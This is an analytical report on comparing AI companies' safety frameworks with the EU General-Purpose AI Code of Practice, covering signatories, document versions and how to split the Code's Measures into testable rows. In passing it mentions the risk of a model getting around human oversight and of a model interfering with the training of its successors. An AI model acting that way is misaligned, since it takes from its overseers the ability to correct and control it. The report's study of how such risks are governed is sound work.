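# Comparing AI Developers' Safety Frameworks with the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice: Methods and Their Limits

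## The Code's safety chapter and the company policies compared with it

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that helps AI companies comply with the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. Its Safety and Security chapter covers the most serious risks from the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Several of the companies that build these models also publish their own policies on these risks. Analysts assess how far the policies satisfy the chapter by building a crosswalk, a table that pairs clauses from two documents and states how they relate.

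The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting of the Code. The process began in July 2024 and involved more than 1,400 participants, by the Commission's count. The Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025. Besides the Safety and Security chapter, the Code has chapters on transparency and copyright, which apply to every provider of a general-purpose model. Comparisons with safety policies leave out those two chapters, so "the Code" below means the Safety and Security chapter unless the context clearly refers to the whole document.

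### Which models and companies the chapter covers

A general-purpose AI model can competently do a wide range of tasks, whatever product it is used in. The chapter covers only a small class of these models, those "with systemic risk". Systemic risk is the AI Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models can cause to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This harm can spread through the many products that use a model.

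In practice the main test is computing power. The law presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. According to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will, which can be before training ends. The provider may argue that its model is nonetheless not among the most advanced, but it carries the burden of proof. It may not argue that its safeguards have removed the risk, because the Commission considers safeguards part of managing the risk and still counts such a model in the class. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative. The same rules apply to American, Chinese and other foreign developers that place their models on the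 EU market.

The experts who led the work on the chapter assumed that it would cover only about five to 15 providers, according to their statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the final text. They also warned that the compute threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, and urged the Commission to use its powers to adjust it. Their assumption matters when the chapter is applied to a smaller developer, because they were writing for the few companies at the frontier.

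### Article 55 and the effect of a signature

The chapter sets out procedures for meeting four legal duties that Article 55 of the AI Act states in a sentence each. The article's text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. The provider must evaluate its model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level, track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, and give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity.

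Signing the Code gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with those duties. It adds no new ones, since the European Commission says the Code "does not impose obligations" beyond the Act. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for showing compliance. For signatories, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they adhere to the Code.

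Article 55 reserves the presumption of conformity for companies that follow a European harmonised standard, a technical standard that a European body adopts at the Commission's request. Until such a standard appears, providers "may rely on" a code of practice to demonstrate compliance, which is weaker than a presumption. An article on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' notes, therefore overstates the Code's legal effect when it credits signatories with a "presumption of compliance".

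A company that does not sign the Code must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means. The European Commission's *General FAQ* suggests, for example, a gap analysis that compares the company's measures with those in the Code. The company can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how it works. Signatories may opt out of whole chapters, but they then lose the benefit of signing for the matters those chapters cover. They may also withdraw from the Code at any time. If the text changes, the Commission will invite them to sign the new version.

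A clause missing from a company's policy therefore does not by itself prove that the company has broken the law, whether or not it has signed the Code. If it has signed, though, the missing clause is a fair reason to ask how it is keeping its commitment to the Code.

### The ten Commitments and their Measures

The chapter has two levels of requirement. A Commitment states a duty, and its numbered Measures set out how to fulfil it. In brief, signatories commit to the following:

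1. **Safety and Security Framework:** write, carry out and update a framework for managing systemic risk.
2. **Risk identification:** work out which systemic risks the model poses and develop scenarios for each.
3. **Risk analysis:** study each risk through model evaluations, risk modelling, estimates of probability and severity, and monitoring after release.
4. **Risk acceptance:** set criteria for acceptable risk and proceed with a model only if it meets them.
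5. **Safety mitigations:** put in place safeguards that hold up against attempts to defeat them.
6. **Security mitigations:** protect the model against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release.
7. **Model Reports:** report to the AI Office on each model, its risks and its safeguards before placing it on the market.
8. **Responsibility:** assign responsibility for systemic risk across the organisation, with resources to match.
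9. **Serious incidents:** track, document and report them.
10. **Documentation:** keep records for the AI Office and publish summaries where necessary.

These ten Commitments contain 32 Measures, with only one in Commitment 5 but seven in Commitment 7. The appendices add detail, including four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyber offence; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

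Commitment 8, for example, is divided into three measures, which cover clear responsibilities (Measure 8.1), resources (Measure 8.2), and a healthy risk culture (Measure 8.3). Under Measure 8.1, the company must assign four responsibilities: overseeing its risk management, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that the whole arrangement is adequate. It allocates these across levels from the board down to operational teams and, where it has them, auditors.

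The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, is a legal analysis of Commitment 8 alone. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which its abstract identifies as most in need of clarification, and offers a detailed checklist for that Measure only. A crosswalk with one row per Commitment would therefore hide much of the detail within each Commitment.

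### Three kinds of document with similar names

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic calls its policy the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. These policies usually cover a few dangers, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI escaping human control. For each danger, the company typically describes a level of capability at which it becomes serious, how the company tests for that level, and which safeguards it will then apply. Most policies also cover protection against model theft, who makes decisions, and how the company will revise the policy.

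Commitment 1 requires each signatory to have a Safety and Security Framework. The framework covers much of the same material as the company policies, but Measure 1.1 sets its minimum contents, some of which a company might leave out of a policy it wrote for itself. For example, the signatory must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached so far. It must also describe whether, and by what process, input from governments and other outsiders affects its decisions to go ahead with a model.

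The Model Report is narrower because it covers a particular model. It contains the evidence and reasoning behind the company's decision to release that model: evaluation results with random samples of the model's outputs, a description of the safeguards and their limits, and a detailed justification for treating the remaining risk as acceptable.

| | Frontier safety framework | Safety and Security Framework | Model Report |
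|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The company's general approach | The company's general approach | One model, or several closely linked ones |
| Source of the required contents | The company's own choice, subject to any law that applies | Measure 1.1 | Measures 7.1 to 7.5 |
| Readers | The public | The AI Office, unredacted | The AI Office, with redactions only where national security law requires them |
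| Timing | The company's own schedule | Final approval at least two weeks before the model goes on the market | By the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later in some cases |
| Regular review | The company's own schedule | At least every 12 months | At least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |

A company may submit its public framework to the AI Office unchanged, submit an expanded version, or write a different document. Some companies also publish separate compliance documents. Outsiders therefore cannot assume that the regulator has the same text they are reading. Measure 10.2 provides for public summaries of the Framework and the Model Reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and the company may remove sensitive commercial information.

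### Who has signed, and what the Commission can now enforce

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories to the Code: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI, IBM, ServiceNow, Cohere, WRITER, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Pleias, LINAGORA, Bria AI, Almawave, Fastweb, Domyn, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, a choice it announced on 31 July 2025, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). It must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules.

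The list of signatories changes, so a crosswalk should give the date its author consulted it. An earlier copy from the European Commission included a company called Accexible, which is missing from the later one. The safety chapter may not currently apply to every company on the list, because providers with no systemic-risk model can also sign. If the drafters' figure of five to 15 providers with such models is roughly right, a good number of the 21 signatories have none.

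Some large developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Meta, have not signed the Code. Joel Kaplan, a senior Meta executive, announced on 18 July 2025 that Meta "won't be signing it", in a post reproduced by Mondaq. An analyst can still compare these companies' policies with the Code, but the result shows how far each policy is from a standard the company never accepted.

The duties in Article 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. During the year between, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet fully implemented the Code as acting in good faith. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The AI Office has sole authority to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes. It can request information,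 demand access to a model for evaluation, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm WSGR's client note *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

The start date held even though the EU postponed other parts of the Act. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, moved the rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and later, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office still prefers to start with technical dialogues with companies, which the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "a first tool of choice", and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. It has begun to use some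 of those powers, and sent its first round of formal information requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In late November, Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

### What people use a crosswalk for

A crosswalk between company policies and the Code usually has a row for each of the Code's requirements and a column for each company. Each cell compares one requirement with one company's policy.

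Different users want different things from a crosswalk. A regulator wants to know where a company's measures fall short and what to ask about next. The gap analysis that the Commission suggests to non-signatories is a crosswalk of this kind. A company wants either to find out what it still has to write or to show that it has already done the work. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI set out how its practices align with the Code, according to *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026). Raters, the outside groups that grade companies on safety, want verdicts they can compare across companies. Researchers tend to ask which requirements most companies already met on paper and which were new.

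The Code is used for these comparisons partly because it has few alternatives. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called its safety chapter "the clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models, and thought it might also influence expectations outside Europe.

Here is a single cell. The requirement comes from Measure 1.3; the company and its sentence are invented.

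| Requirement | Company's text | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the Framework every 12 months after placing a model on the market, or sooner if there are reasonable grounds to think that it has become inadequate or that the company is not following it. Check both its adequacy and the company's adherence. | "We will review this policy at least once a year." | Partial match | The yearly interval is there. The text contains no trigger for an earlier review and no check on whether the company followed the policy. |

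A partial match means the developer's text covers only some of the requirement, or covers it in weaker or narrower terms. A second reader could disagree even in a case this small. "Review" might reasonably include checking whether staff had followed the policy, so a lenient grader would give credit for that, while a strict one would want the text to say it explicitly.

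## Choosing which company documents and versions to compare

Graders can disagree more when they read different documents from the same company than when they interpret the same sentence. For example, the Code requires every signatory to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for manipulation, but its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document about the company's legal duties, includes it. An analyst who reads only the policy will mark the requirement as missing, even though the framework at least partly matches it.

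### What each kind of document is evidence of

A public frontier safety framework is better evidence of what a company has chosen to promise than of what it does to comply with the law. Anthropic warns in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, that the policy is "not designed to be comprehensive" on regulation, and that it will meet further legal requirements through separate documents. Gaps between this policy and the Code are therefore to be expected.

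A compliance document shows how a company says it meets the law, and is usually the public text closest to what the AI Office receives. But it is less useful for comparisons because the company wrote it to address the legal requirements, so it will tend to match them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, has published a template framework based on the Code (METR, 2025). The text of a framework that followed this template would match much of the Code's Safety and Security chapter, even if the company had changed nothing else.

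A system card is a report that a company publishes about a particular model, usually at release. It is evidence of what the company did for that model. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), a table that compares company frameworks with the Code's requirements on governance and reporting, cites the system card for OpenAI's GPT-5 in its row on Model Reports. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group had concluded that one version of GPT-5 reached the company's "High" capability threshold, so OpenAI needed sufficient safeguards before release. The card does not commit OpenAI to doing the same for its next model. A system card is also not the same as a Model Report, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the two as separate documents.

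Survey answers can fill gaps in the public record, though outsiders can rarely check them. An analyst who mixes them with published text may also reward companies simply for replying. Only five of the nine developers graded in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) returned its questionnaire: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai.

The best evidence of compliance is the Safety and Security Framework and the Model Reports that a signatory gives to the AI Office. These are unpublished, so outside analysts have to grade public documents instead.

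### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. The act requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic said the new document would serve "for SB 53 and other regulatory requirements", while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary policy. Later, when it introduced the third version of the voluntary policy, Anthropic listed the EU's Code among the requirements it addresses through public documents such as the Frontier Compliance Framework.

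The compliance framework describes how Anthropic sorts its models into capability tiers, what safeguards it applies, how it protects model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and how it responds to safety incidents. The Future of Life Institute quotes the framework's broad definition of systemic risk as covering foreseeable and material risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, "including but not limited to" more than 50 deaths in a single incident or $1 billion in financial damage.

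Anthropic's voluntary policy covers much worse outcomes. In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, the company uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and sets no numerical threshold. It explains in a footnote that it uses the term in its plain meaning and addresses statutory thresholds in separate compliance frameworks.

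Suppose criminals used a model to shut down a hospital network, killing 80 people and causing $2 billion in losses. The attack would clearly fall within the definition in Anthropic's compliance framework, but it would be far less severe than the examples in the company's voluntary policy. Whether Anthropic's idea of risk appears as broad as the AI Act's therefore depends almost entirely on which document the analyst chooses.

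The voluntary policy's definition of catastrophic risk has also changed. The first version (Anthropic, 2023) defined it as large-scale devastation and gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples. An analyst working from that version would record a figure that is missing from the current one.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI has a similar pair of documents. Its voluntary policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), concerns new risks of "severe harm". According to the Future of Life Institute, this means thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

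The Frontier Governance Framework, published on 28 May 2026, uses much lower figures. It includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, the older document's figures are at least 40 times as high for deaths and 200 times as high for money. OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

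Both companies' compliance documents use the same figures, which probably come from Californian law. Each company wrote its document for that law as well as for the Code, and Anthropic mentions the law as one that may define such terms with specific thresholds. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk also covers harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, which death counts and dollar amounts measure poorly. Both companies' definitions can cover such harm too, because they introduce the figures with the word "including". An analyst who records "systemic risk means more than 50 deaths" would therefore describe the definitions too narrowly.

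The four documents also differ on the risks that the Code requires every signatory to assess:

| | Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 | Anthropic: Frontier Compliance Framework, March 2026 | OpenAI: Preparedness Framework, version 2 | OpenAI: Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scale of harm** | Existential threats or global destabilisation; no figure | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion |
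| **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear** | Thresholds for chemical and biological weapons | Included | Chemical and biological tracked; nuclear and radiological under research | Included, with safeguards mainly for chemical and biological threats |
| **Cyber offence** | No threshold | Included | Tracked | Included, with three tiers |
| **Harmful manipulation** | No threshold | Included | Not among the tracked categories | Included, with no tiers yet |
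| **Loss of control** | Threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Included | AI self-improvement tracked; long-range autonomy under research | Included, with three tiers, most of them exploratory |

Unlike the voluntary policies, the compliance documents cover all four risks by name, but their coverage of a risk can still be limited. OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation "exploratory" and does not yet estimate that risk's probability and severity, though it does for the other three. It thinks monitoring after release may address manipulation better than testing beforehand.

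A voluntary policy can still cover models or uses that a compliance document leaves out. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers models that meet either California's definition of a frontier model or the EU's definition of a general-purpose model with systemic risk. Its risk processes apply to models that OpenAI has released externally, but to internal use only "in some cases", and then only to the risk that a model will get around human oversight. A model that OpenAI used only in its own research could therefore fall largely outside the document. OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework does not depend on legal compute thresholds. Anthropic's voluntary policy directly addresses AI systems that developers use heavily inside their own companies, where a model might interfere with the training of its successors.

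### Which document to use for the Code

A comparison with the Code should start with the developer's compliance document. OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as the "publicly available summary" of its Safety and Security Framework. *EU AI Act*, an OpenAI help page for customers, also refers readers to the Frontier Governance Framework for how the company's practices align with the Code. An analyst who uses only the Preparedness Framework is assessing a document that OpenAI did not write to show compliance with the Code.

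The choice of document also affects which body a crosswalk lists as responsible for overseeing systemic risk, which Measure 8.1 requires a company to assign. Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees decisions and can reverse them, as the Future of Life Institute recorded. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, the board of a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. A crosswalk should account for the subsidiary because it is the legal provider of OpenAI's systemic-risk models in the EU and has direct responsibility under the Code.

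Dropping the voluntary policy would still be a mistake. When OpenAI (2026) published the newer Frontier Governance Framework, it called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" for managing the most serious risks and said the newer text applied relevant parts of it to specific legal obligations. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), the July statement on its alignment with the Code, again presented the two frameworks as working together. The Frontier Governance Framework also refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI decides on releases.

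Putting the two documents in separate columns lets a reader see whether the company made a promise voluntarily, in response to the law, or both. Pooling them and taking whichever passage best fits each requirement is reasonable where one document refers to the other. Elsewhere, it can produce a policy that nobody wrote, such as one that combines a broad list of risks from one text with safeguards that the company promised only for the far larger harms in the other.

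### Old versions in new columns

An analyst can choose the right document but use the wrong version of it. In its late-2025 table, the Future of Life Institute headed the Google DeepMind column "Frontier Safety Framework (3.0)", dated 22 September 2025, but three cells in that column, on decision-making, advice and oversight, are labelled "[Version 2.0]". These cells describe how Google's internal councils would approve responses when a model reached an alert threshold, and how one council would periodically review the framework's implementation.

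The Institute helpfully labelled the cells so that readers can see where the text came from, but it did not explain why the older text still counted. Google DeepMind might have kept these arrangements, moved them to another document or dropped them, and each possibility would call for a different assessment. Anyone who copied the cells without their labels would report version 2.0's promises as current. All three cells concern Measure 8.1 or the decision to proceed with a model, so mixing versions affects most of what the table contains about who is responsible for risk at Google DeepMind.

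The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 edition has a different problem, which is that it didn't use the same types of documents for each company. It used both Anthropic's voluntary policy and its compliance framework, but only OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025. OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework six days before the evidence cut-off of 3 June 2026.

As a result, the row on known risks compares unlike things. Anthropic's cell includes the threshold of 50 deaths and all four of the Code's specified risks, while OpenAI's has the threshold of thousands of deaths and doesn't mention harmful manipulation. A reader could easily conclude that Anthropic defined risk more broadly and covered more of the Code. Most of that difference would disappear if the table included both companies' compliance documents. The Institute's panel might still have given the same grades,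 since its members weigh the evidence at their own discretion. Six days is very little time to add a document to a survey of nine companies, but a note that the document had appeared too late would have been enough.

The same edition used version 3.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, although version 3.3 had taken effect on 26 May, eight days before the cut-off. The changes in version 3.3 included a revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons (Anthropic, 2026), so when the Institute published its grades in July, the sheet was at least one version out of date on a risk that the Code names. Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and any crosswalk that took a few months to prepare would have been hard to keep current.

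Some revisions change which parts of a document count as promises. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy was a complete rewrite that separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, with the two side by side in one table. For models that could help produce novel chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers have security roughly equal to SL4, a demanding level on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing safeguards to more potential uses, and to share policy recommendations on the most worrying threats. It says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. An analyst looking for a match with the Code's Commitment 6, on security, could mistake the SL4 recommendation for a company commitment.

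### Companies with no public framework

By 22 July 2025, the French developer Mistral had committed to signing the Code, according to MLex's *Anthropic to sign EU AI Act's code of practice for AI models* (2025), and the Commission lists it as a signatory. But the Future of Life Institute found no public safety framework from Mistral when preparing the Summer 2026 edition.

Mistral may have written a framework and given it to the AI Office without publishing it. It may instead have had no model with systemic risk, in which case the chapter's duties would not yet have applied. Or it may have failed to write a framework that the Code required, and only this would breach its commitment. The lack of a public document is not enough for an outsider to determine which explanation is right.

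Measure 10.2 of the Code requires public summaries only where necessary. If Mistral has a systemic-risk model, an analyst can fairly ask why it has published no summary, but the company might answer that none was necessary.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is a published summary of a fuller document, so a detail missing from it may be in the version that OpenAI gave to the AI Office. The cautious verdict for such a detail is "not found in the public summary".

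A company can have internal rules without a public framework, and an analyst who reads only published frameworks would miss them. In its late-2025 table, the Future of Life Institute found no public framework from Z.ai but recorded that the company had a written policy of promptly notifying a regulator if safety tests showed that a model exceeded its "unacceptable-risk" threshold. In the same row, the Institute found that OpenAI, which had a detailed public framework, had no written requirement to notify any outside body in that situation.

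The wording used for an empty cell therefore matters. In 2025 the Institute wrote "No safety framework publicly found", which reports the result of a search. In 2026 it headed Mistral's column "No Public Safety Framework", a stronger claim that a reader could more easily shorten to "no safety framework". It filled some of Mistral's cells with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, general pledges from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and noted that these were "just for reference". That note is important because every company that signed the pledges agreed to the same text, which contains nothing about how Mistral in particular manages risk.

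### What to record

A few habits would prevent most of these problems:

1. **Identify each document by company, title, version and date.** A title is not enough. In METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve company policies, the entry for Microsoft is also called the Frontier Governance Framework.
2. **Give the version and page in every cell.** The Future of Life Institute did this for many cells in its 2026 edition. If a passage appears only in an older version, it belongs in a note, and the cell should reflect the current text.
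3. **Set a cut-off date and check every company's website on that day.** The crosswalk should list any relevant document that was public by then but left out, with the reason.
4. **Use the same kinds of document for every company.** If one company's column includes a compliance document, the analyst should look for one from each of the others and record where there was none to find.
5. **State the scale of harm and the models covered at the top of each column.** Otherwise readers may assume that two companies' promises apply to the same risks and the same models.
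6. **Describe an absence as the result of a search.** "No public framework found on 3 June 2026" is a claim that a later reader can check and correct.
7. **Recheck the cells when a new version appears.** Anthropic (2026) publishes a marked-up copy showing the changes in each version from 3.1 to 3.4, so an analyst can often limit the work to the affected cells. After a complete rewrite such as version 3.0, every cell needs a fresh reading.

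## Reading the Code's requirements and splitting them into testable parts

After choosing the company documents, an analyst has to turn the Code's text into rows. Most of the Code's 32 Measures are too large for a single row because they contain several duties, and a company can meet some of these while missing others.

Measure 3.5, on monitoring a model after release, contains several requirements. A signatory must gather information about what the model can do and how it behaves in use. It must also give independent outside evaluators free access to the model, publish its criteria for choosing them, and not retaliate against those who test responsibly and publish what they find. One company might monitor its model well but give outsiders no access, while another might give them access but monitor poorly. If the measure had only one row, both companies would get "partial match", and the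 reader couldn't tell how they differ.

If a company could meet one part of a row and fail another, the row needs splitting again.

### Conditions that disappear when a sentence stands alone

Splitting a requirement can introduce errors, because the words that limit it are often elsewhere in the Code. The full text in the Future of Life Institute's online edition contains several such cases.

The wording that introduces a list in the Code determines whether its items are mandatory. The Glossary defines "including" as introducing the minimum that a term requires, so whatever follows it is mandatory. Items after "such as" or "e.g." are only illustrations. Under Measure 5.1, for example, safeguards must be appropriate, "including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". Robustness therefore needs its own row in the comparison table, but the eight example safeguards that follow, such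 as filtering training data or limiting access to vetted users, do not. Measure 3.5 falls in between, because signatories must take its eleven example monitoring methods into account but need not use them all.

Exceptions can also appear outside the Measure they affect. Commitment 6, on security, exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. This exemption appears in the text of the Commitment but in neither of its two Measures. An analyst who copied only the Measures into a table could mark a small developer down for lacking protections it does not need.

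Some requirements depend on others. Measure 1.1 requires a company to forecast when its models will exceed the highest risk tier they have already reached, but only for risks for which the company has defined tiers. If a company has no tiers for harmful manipulation, it will therefore have no forecast for that risk either, and marking these as separate failures would count one gap twice.

### Splitting Measure 4.1 step by step

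Measure 4.1 concerns how a company decides whether a model's risks are acceptable. It relies mainly on systemic risk tiers, each of which corresponds to a level of risk from a model.

The Measure opens by requiring signatories to describe and justify, in their Framework, how they will make this decision. This sentence does not need its own row, because it is followed by "To do so" and three numbered points, and a company fulfils it by fulfilling those points. Measure 1.1 also requires the Framework to describe and justify the criteria, and refers to Measure 4.1 for the details, so one set of rows can cite both Measures.

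The first numbered point covers the tiers. A signatory must define appropriate tiers for each risk it has identified, and they must meet three conditions:

- The company defines them in terms of model capabilities. It may add other metrics, such as estimates of risk or the model's propensities, meaning how the model tends to behave.
- They are measurable.
- They include at least one tier that the model has not reached.

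These conditions apply to each risk separately, so a company can meet a condition for one risk but not for another. Since every signatory must cover four risks, the three conditions alone require 12 judgements per company.

A company may use other appropriate criteria instead of tiers only if tiers do not suit the risk and the risk is not one of the mandatory four. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has no tiers yet for harmful manipulation. The exception cannot apply here, because manipulation is one of the four, but an analyst who remembered only that the Code allows "other criteria" might miss this. The fuller document that OpenAI gives to the AI Office might still contain such tiers.

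The second and third points require the company to describe how it will use the tiers and to justify how this use ensures that the risks are acceptable. Both apply to each risk and to the overall risk. If a model were just below the limit on several risks at once, the company would still have to explain why the overall risk was acceptable.

The rest of the Measure covers how to apply the criteria. The company must build in a safety margin in case its assessment is too optimistic. The model's capabilities might improve after testing, the tests might not have brought out everything it can do, or users might find ways around the safeguards.

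The result is ten rows:

| Row | What the company must do | Scope, exceptions and cross-references |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Define tiers in terms of model capabilities | Each risk identified under Measure 2.1; other metrics only as an addition |
| 2 | Make the tiers measurable | Each identified risk |
| 3 | Include at least one tier that the model has not reached | Each identified risk; check again for every new model |
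| 4 | Choose tiers that are appropriate | Each identified risk |
| 5 | Use other appropriate criteria | Replaces rows 1 to 4 only if tiers do not suit the risk and it is not one of the mandatory four |
| 6 | Describe how the tiers or criteria determine whether risk is acceptable | Each identified risk and the overall risk |
| 7 | Justify how using them ensures that risk is acceptable | Each identified risk and the overall risk |
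| 8 | Apply the criteria with an appropriate safety margin | Details go in the Model Report under Measure 7.2 |
| 9 | Allow in the margin for uncertainty about sources of risk, assessments and safeguards | All three |
| 10 | Base the decision on at least the results of risk identification and analysis | Commitments 2 and 3 |

Row 3 is unusual because a company can stop meeting it without changing its policy. Suppose a framework has three tiers. The company meets the condition while its best model is in the second tier. If its next model reaches the third, the company no longer meets the condition and has to add a higher tier. An analyst therefore needs recent test results for the model as well as the policy.

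### What a short paraphrase drops

When the Future of Life Institute compares company policies with the Code, it shortens this requirement to "clear and measurable thresholds". Of the three conditions on tiers, the phrase keeps only measurability, dropping the link to capabilities and the need for a tier that has not been reached. It also omits the safety margin and the overall risk, and adds the word "clear", which is not in Measure 4.1.

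Two invented companies show how this could change a verdict. The first sorts its models into three tiers by the share of tasks they solve in a hacking test: under 30 percent, 30 to 70 percent, and over 70 percent. These thresholds are clear and measurable, but the company fails row 3 because its newest model solves 85 percent and so is already in the top tier. The second company promises not to release any model that it expects to cause more than €500 million of cyber damage a year. This threshold is also clear and arguably measurable, but the company fails row 1 because the threshold is an estimate of harm, which the Code allows only as an addition to capabilities.

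A grader working from the paraphrase could pass both companies. The paraphrase is fine as a heading for general readers, as long as graders can also see the full requirement.

### "Appropriate" and "state of the art"

Even a well-split row can contain a word that leaves much to judgement, most commonly "appropriate". The Glossary defines it as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A company can meet this definition through best practice, the state of the art, or a more innovative approach.

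Best practice is what providers of systemic-risk models accept, at a given time, as the best way to assess and mitigate risks. The state of the art goes beyond best practice, to the forefront of research, governance and technology. According to the Code's first recital, appropriate measures will often need to be at least state of the art, unless a company can conclusively rule out the risk with something less advanced. Under another recital, the depth of assessment should be proportionate to the risk, so a method that is appropriate for one model might be inadequate for a more dangerous one.

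The definitions also allow the standard to change over time. If most developers adopt a better way of testing for biological risks, best practice changes even though the Code stays the same. A verdict on a row that refers to best practice therefore needs a date, and probably a short note on what other developers were doing at the time.

Companies can easily repeat the Code's language. "We conduct state-of-the-art evaluations" matches the words of Measure 3.2 but tells the reader almost nothing. It helps to split the row in two, with one part recording which methods the company names and the other whether experts would consider them state of the art. A careful reader can fill in the first part from the policy, but the second requires technical knowledge, so a lawyer or policy analyst may have to leave it open.

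Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that companies still partly set the definitions that the AI Office enforces, and that safety claims depend on choices about what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. A crosswalk can make some of them visible by recording how each company has defined an open-ended term.

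But her claim that companies do not have to disclose these choices as decisions is too strong for signatories. Measure 7.2 requires them to explain in the Model Report how they decided to proceed with a model. Measure 10.1 also requires them to keep records of key decisions, and of why they chose a particular best practice or state-of-the-art method if they rely on it to follow the Code. Her claim still holds for outside analysts, because the AI Office can ask for those records but the public cannot.

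### Three methods of interpretation

The October 2026 report on Commitment 8 is useful because it explains its method of interpreting the text. The European Commission's analysis uses three common legal methods. Literal interpretation looks at the ordinary meaning of the words, systematic interpretation at the surrounding text and related law, and teleological interpretation at the purpose of the provision. The analysis also considers two general principles of EU law, proportionality and *effet utile* (that a provision should have practical effect). It then compares the Measures with best practice in other safety-critical industries.

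The EU Publications Office published the report, and its catalogue lists the Commission's Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology, which includes the AI Office, as the corporate author, without naming any individuals. But the report is framed as an answer to a research question and ends in recommendations, so it is probably best treated as informed advice rather than a binding ruling. The Code's recitals require readers to interpret the chapter in accordance with AI Office guidance on the AI Act, although it is not obvious that a report of this kind counts as such guidance.

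Analysts can apply the same methods to other Measures. "Measurable", in row 2 above, is a good test because the Glossary does not define it.

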